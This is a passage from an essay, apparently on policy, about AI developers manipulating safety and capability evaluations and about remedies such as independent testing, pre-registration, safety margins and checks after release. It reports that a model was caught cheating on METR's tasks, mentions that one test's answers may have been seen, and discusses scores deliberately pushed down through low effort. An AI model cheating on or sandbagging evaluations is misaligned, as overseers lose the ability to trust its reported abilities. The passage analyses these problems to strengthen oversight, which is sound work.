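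Bates and colleagues assume that nothing the company does in secret affects the trial. This is reasonable when outsiders design and run the test, so their case for a stricter cutoff applies mainly to independent testing. The assumption is a poor one when the developer controls the test, and Perez-Richet and Skreta's warning applies to tests that developers run themselves.

A test can have graded outcomes instead of a single pass or fail. Bates and colleagues also design contracts that let a company earn more when its evidence is stronger, while keeping ineffective products unprofitable on average. These contracts can cover several rounds of testing. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026), a regulator uses the trial's outcome to decide how widely a company may market its treatment. A staged AI release could work similarly, with access widening as evidence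 of safety accumulates.

### Remedies

Independent testing leaves fewer choices to the developer, but only if the testers have enough access. OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning. Without the reasoning, METR might have missed some of the cheating. However, METR's confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its post. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it didn't change its conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR cautions that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Such work would be more credible if testers had the right to publish everything except trade secrets without approval. That right wouldn't have narrowed the 11.3-to-270-hour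 range, which came from the difficulty of the measurement.

Pre-registration deals more directly with choices about scoring and publication. Before testing starts, the developer or tester records the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and how cheating will be treated. Singh and colleagues propose something similar for Chatbot Arena. Organisers would publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. The limit alone would do little to stop retesting, because a developer could enter three versions and then three more. Publishing every score is more useful because readers can count the attempts and allow for luck.

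A developer could still test models privately and register only one it expected to pass. Testers can make this harder by keeping some tasks secret. A registered plan also needs to allow changes when problems arise, because a rigid plan would have stopped OpenAI from replacing the test whose answers Astra may have seen. Testers who depart from a plan could publish the results under both the original and revised methods, as METR did with its three scoring rules.

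A safety margin can allow for error as well as manipulation, for example by comparing the cutoff with the upper end of the uncertainty range instead of the best estimate. For Sol, that would mean using 40 hours instead of 11.3 under METR's standard method. Developers would then have a reason to pay for more precise tests, because an imprecise result would bring extra duties. But some harmless models would need safeguards, and with a range as wide as 13 to 11,400 hours, almost any model would. A margin for random error also doesn't correct a score that the developer has pushed down by making little effort, because such a score can be precise but wrong.

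Checks after release can expose a misleading score by comparing it with how the model performs in use, much as on-road tests did for diesel cars. If customers and researchers find that a model with a reported score of 49 performs like one at 60, the regulator can require the missing safeguards and penalise the developer. The prospect of discovery also reduces the expected profit from manipulating the score. In the drug example, if later monitoring cut an ineffective drug's profit from $1 billion to $100 million, the original 5 percent cutoff would again be strict enough. Hossain and colleagues argue that, in practice, an ineffective drug would rarely earn blockbuster revenue because later monitoring and the market would generally expose it.

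Checks after release work best for faults that show up often and do limited damage each time. Monitoring may give no warning of a rare but catastrophic misuse before it happens. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.
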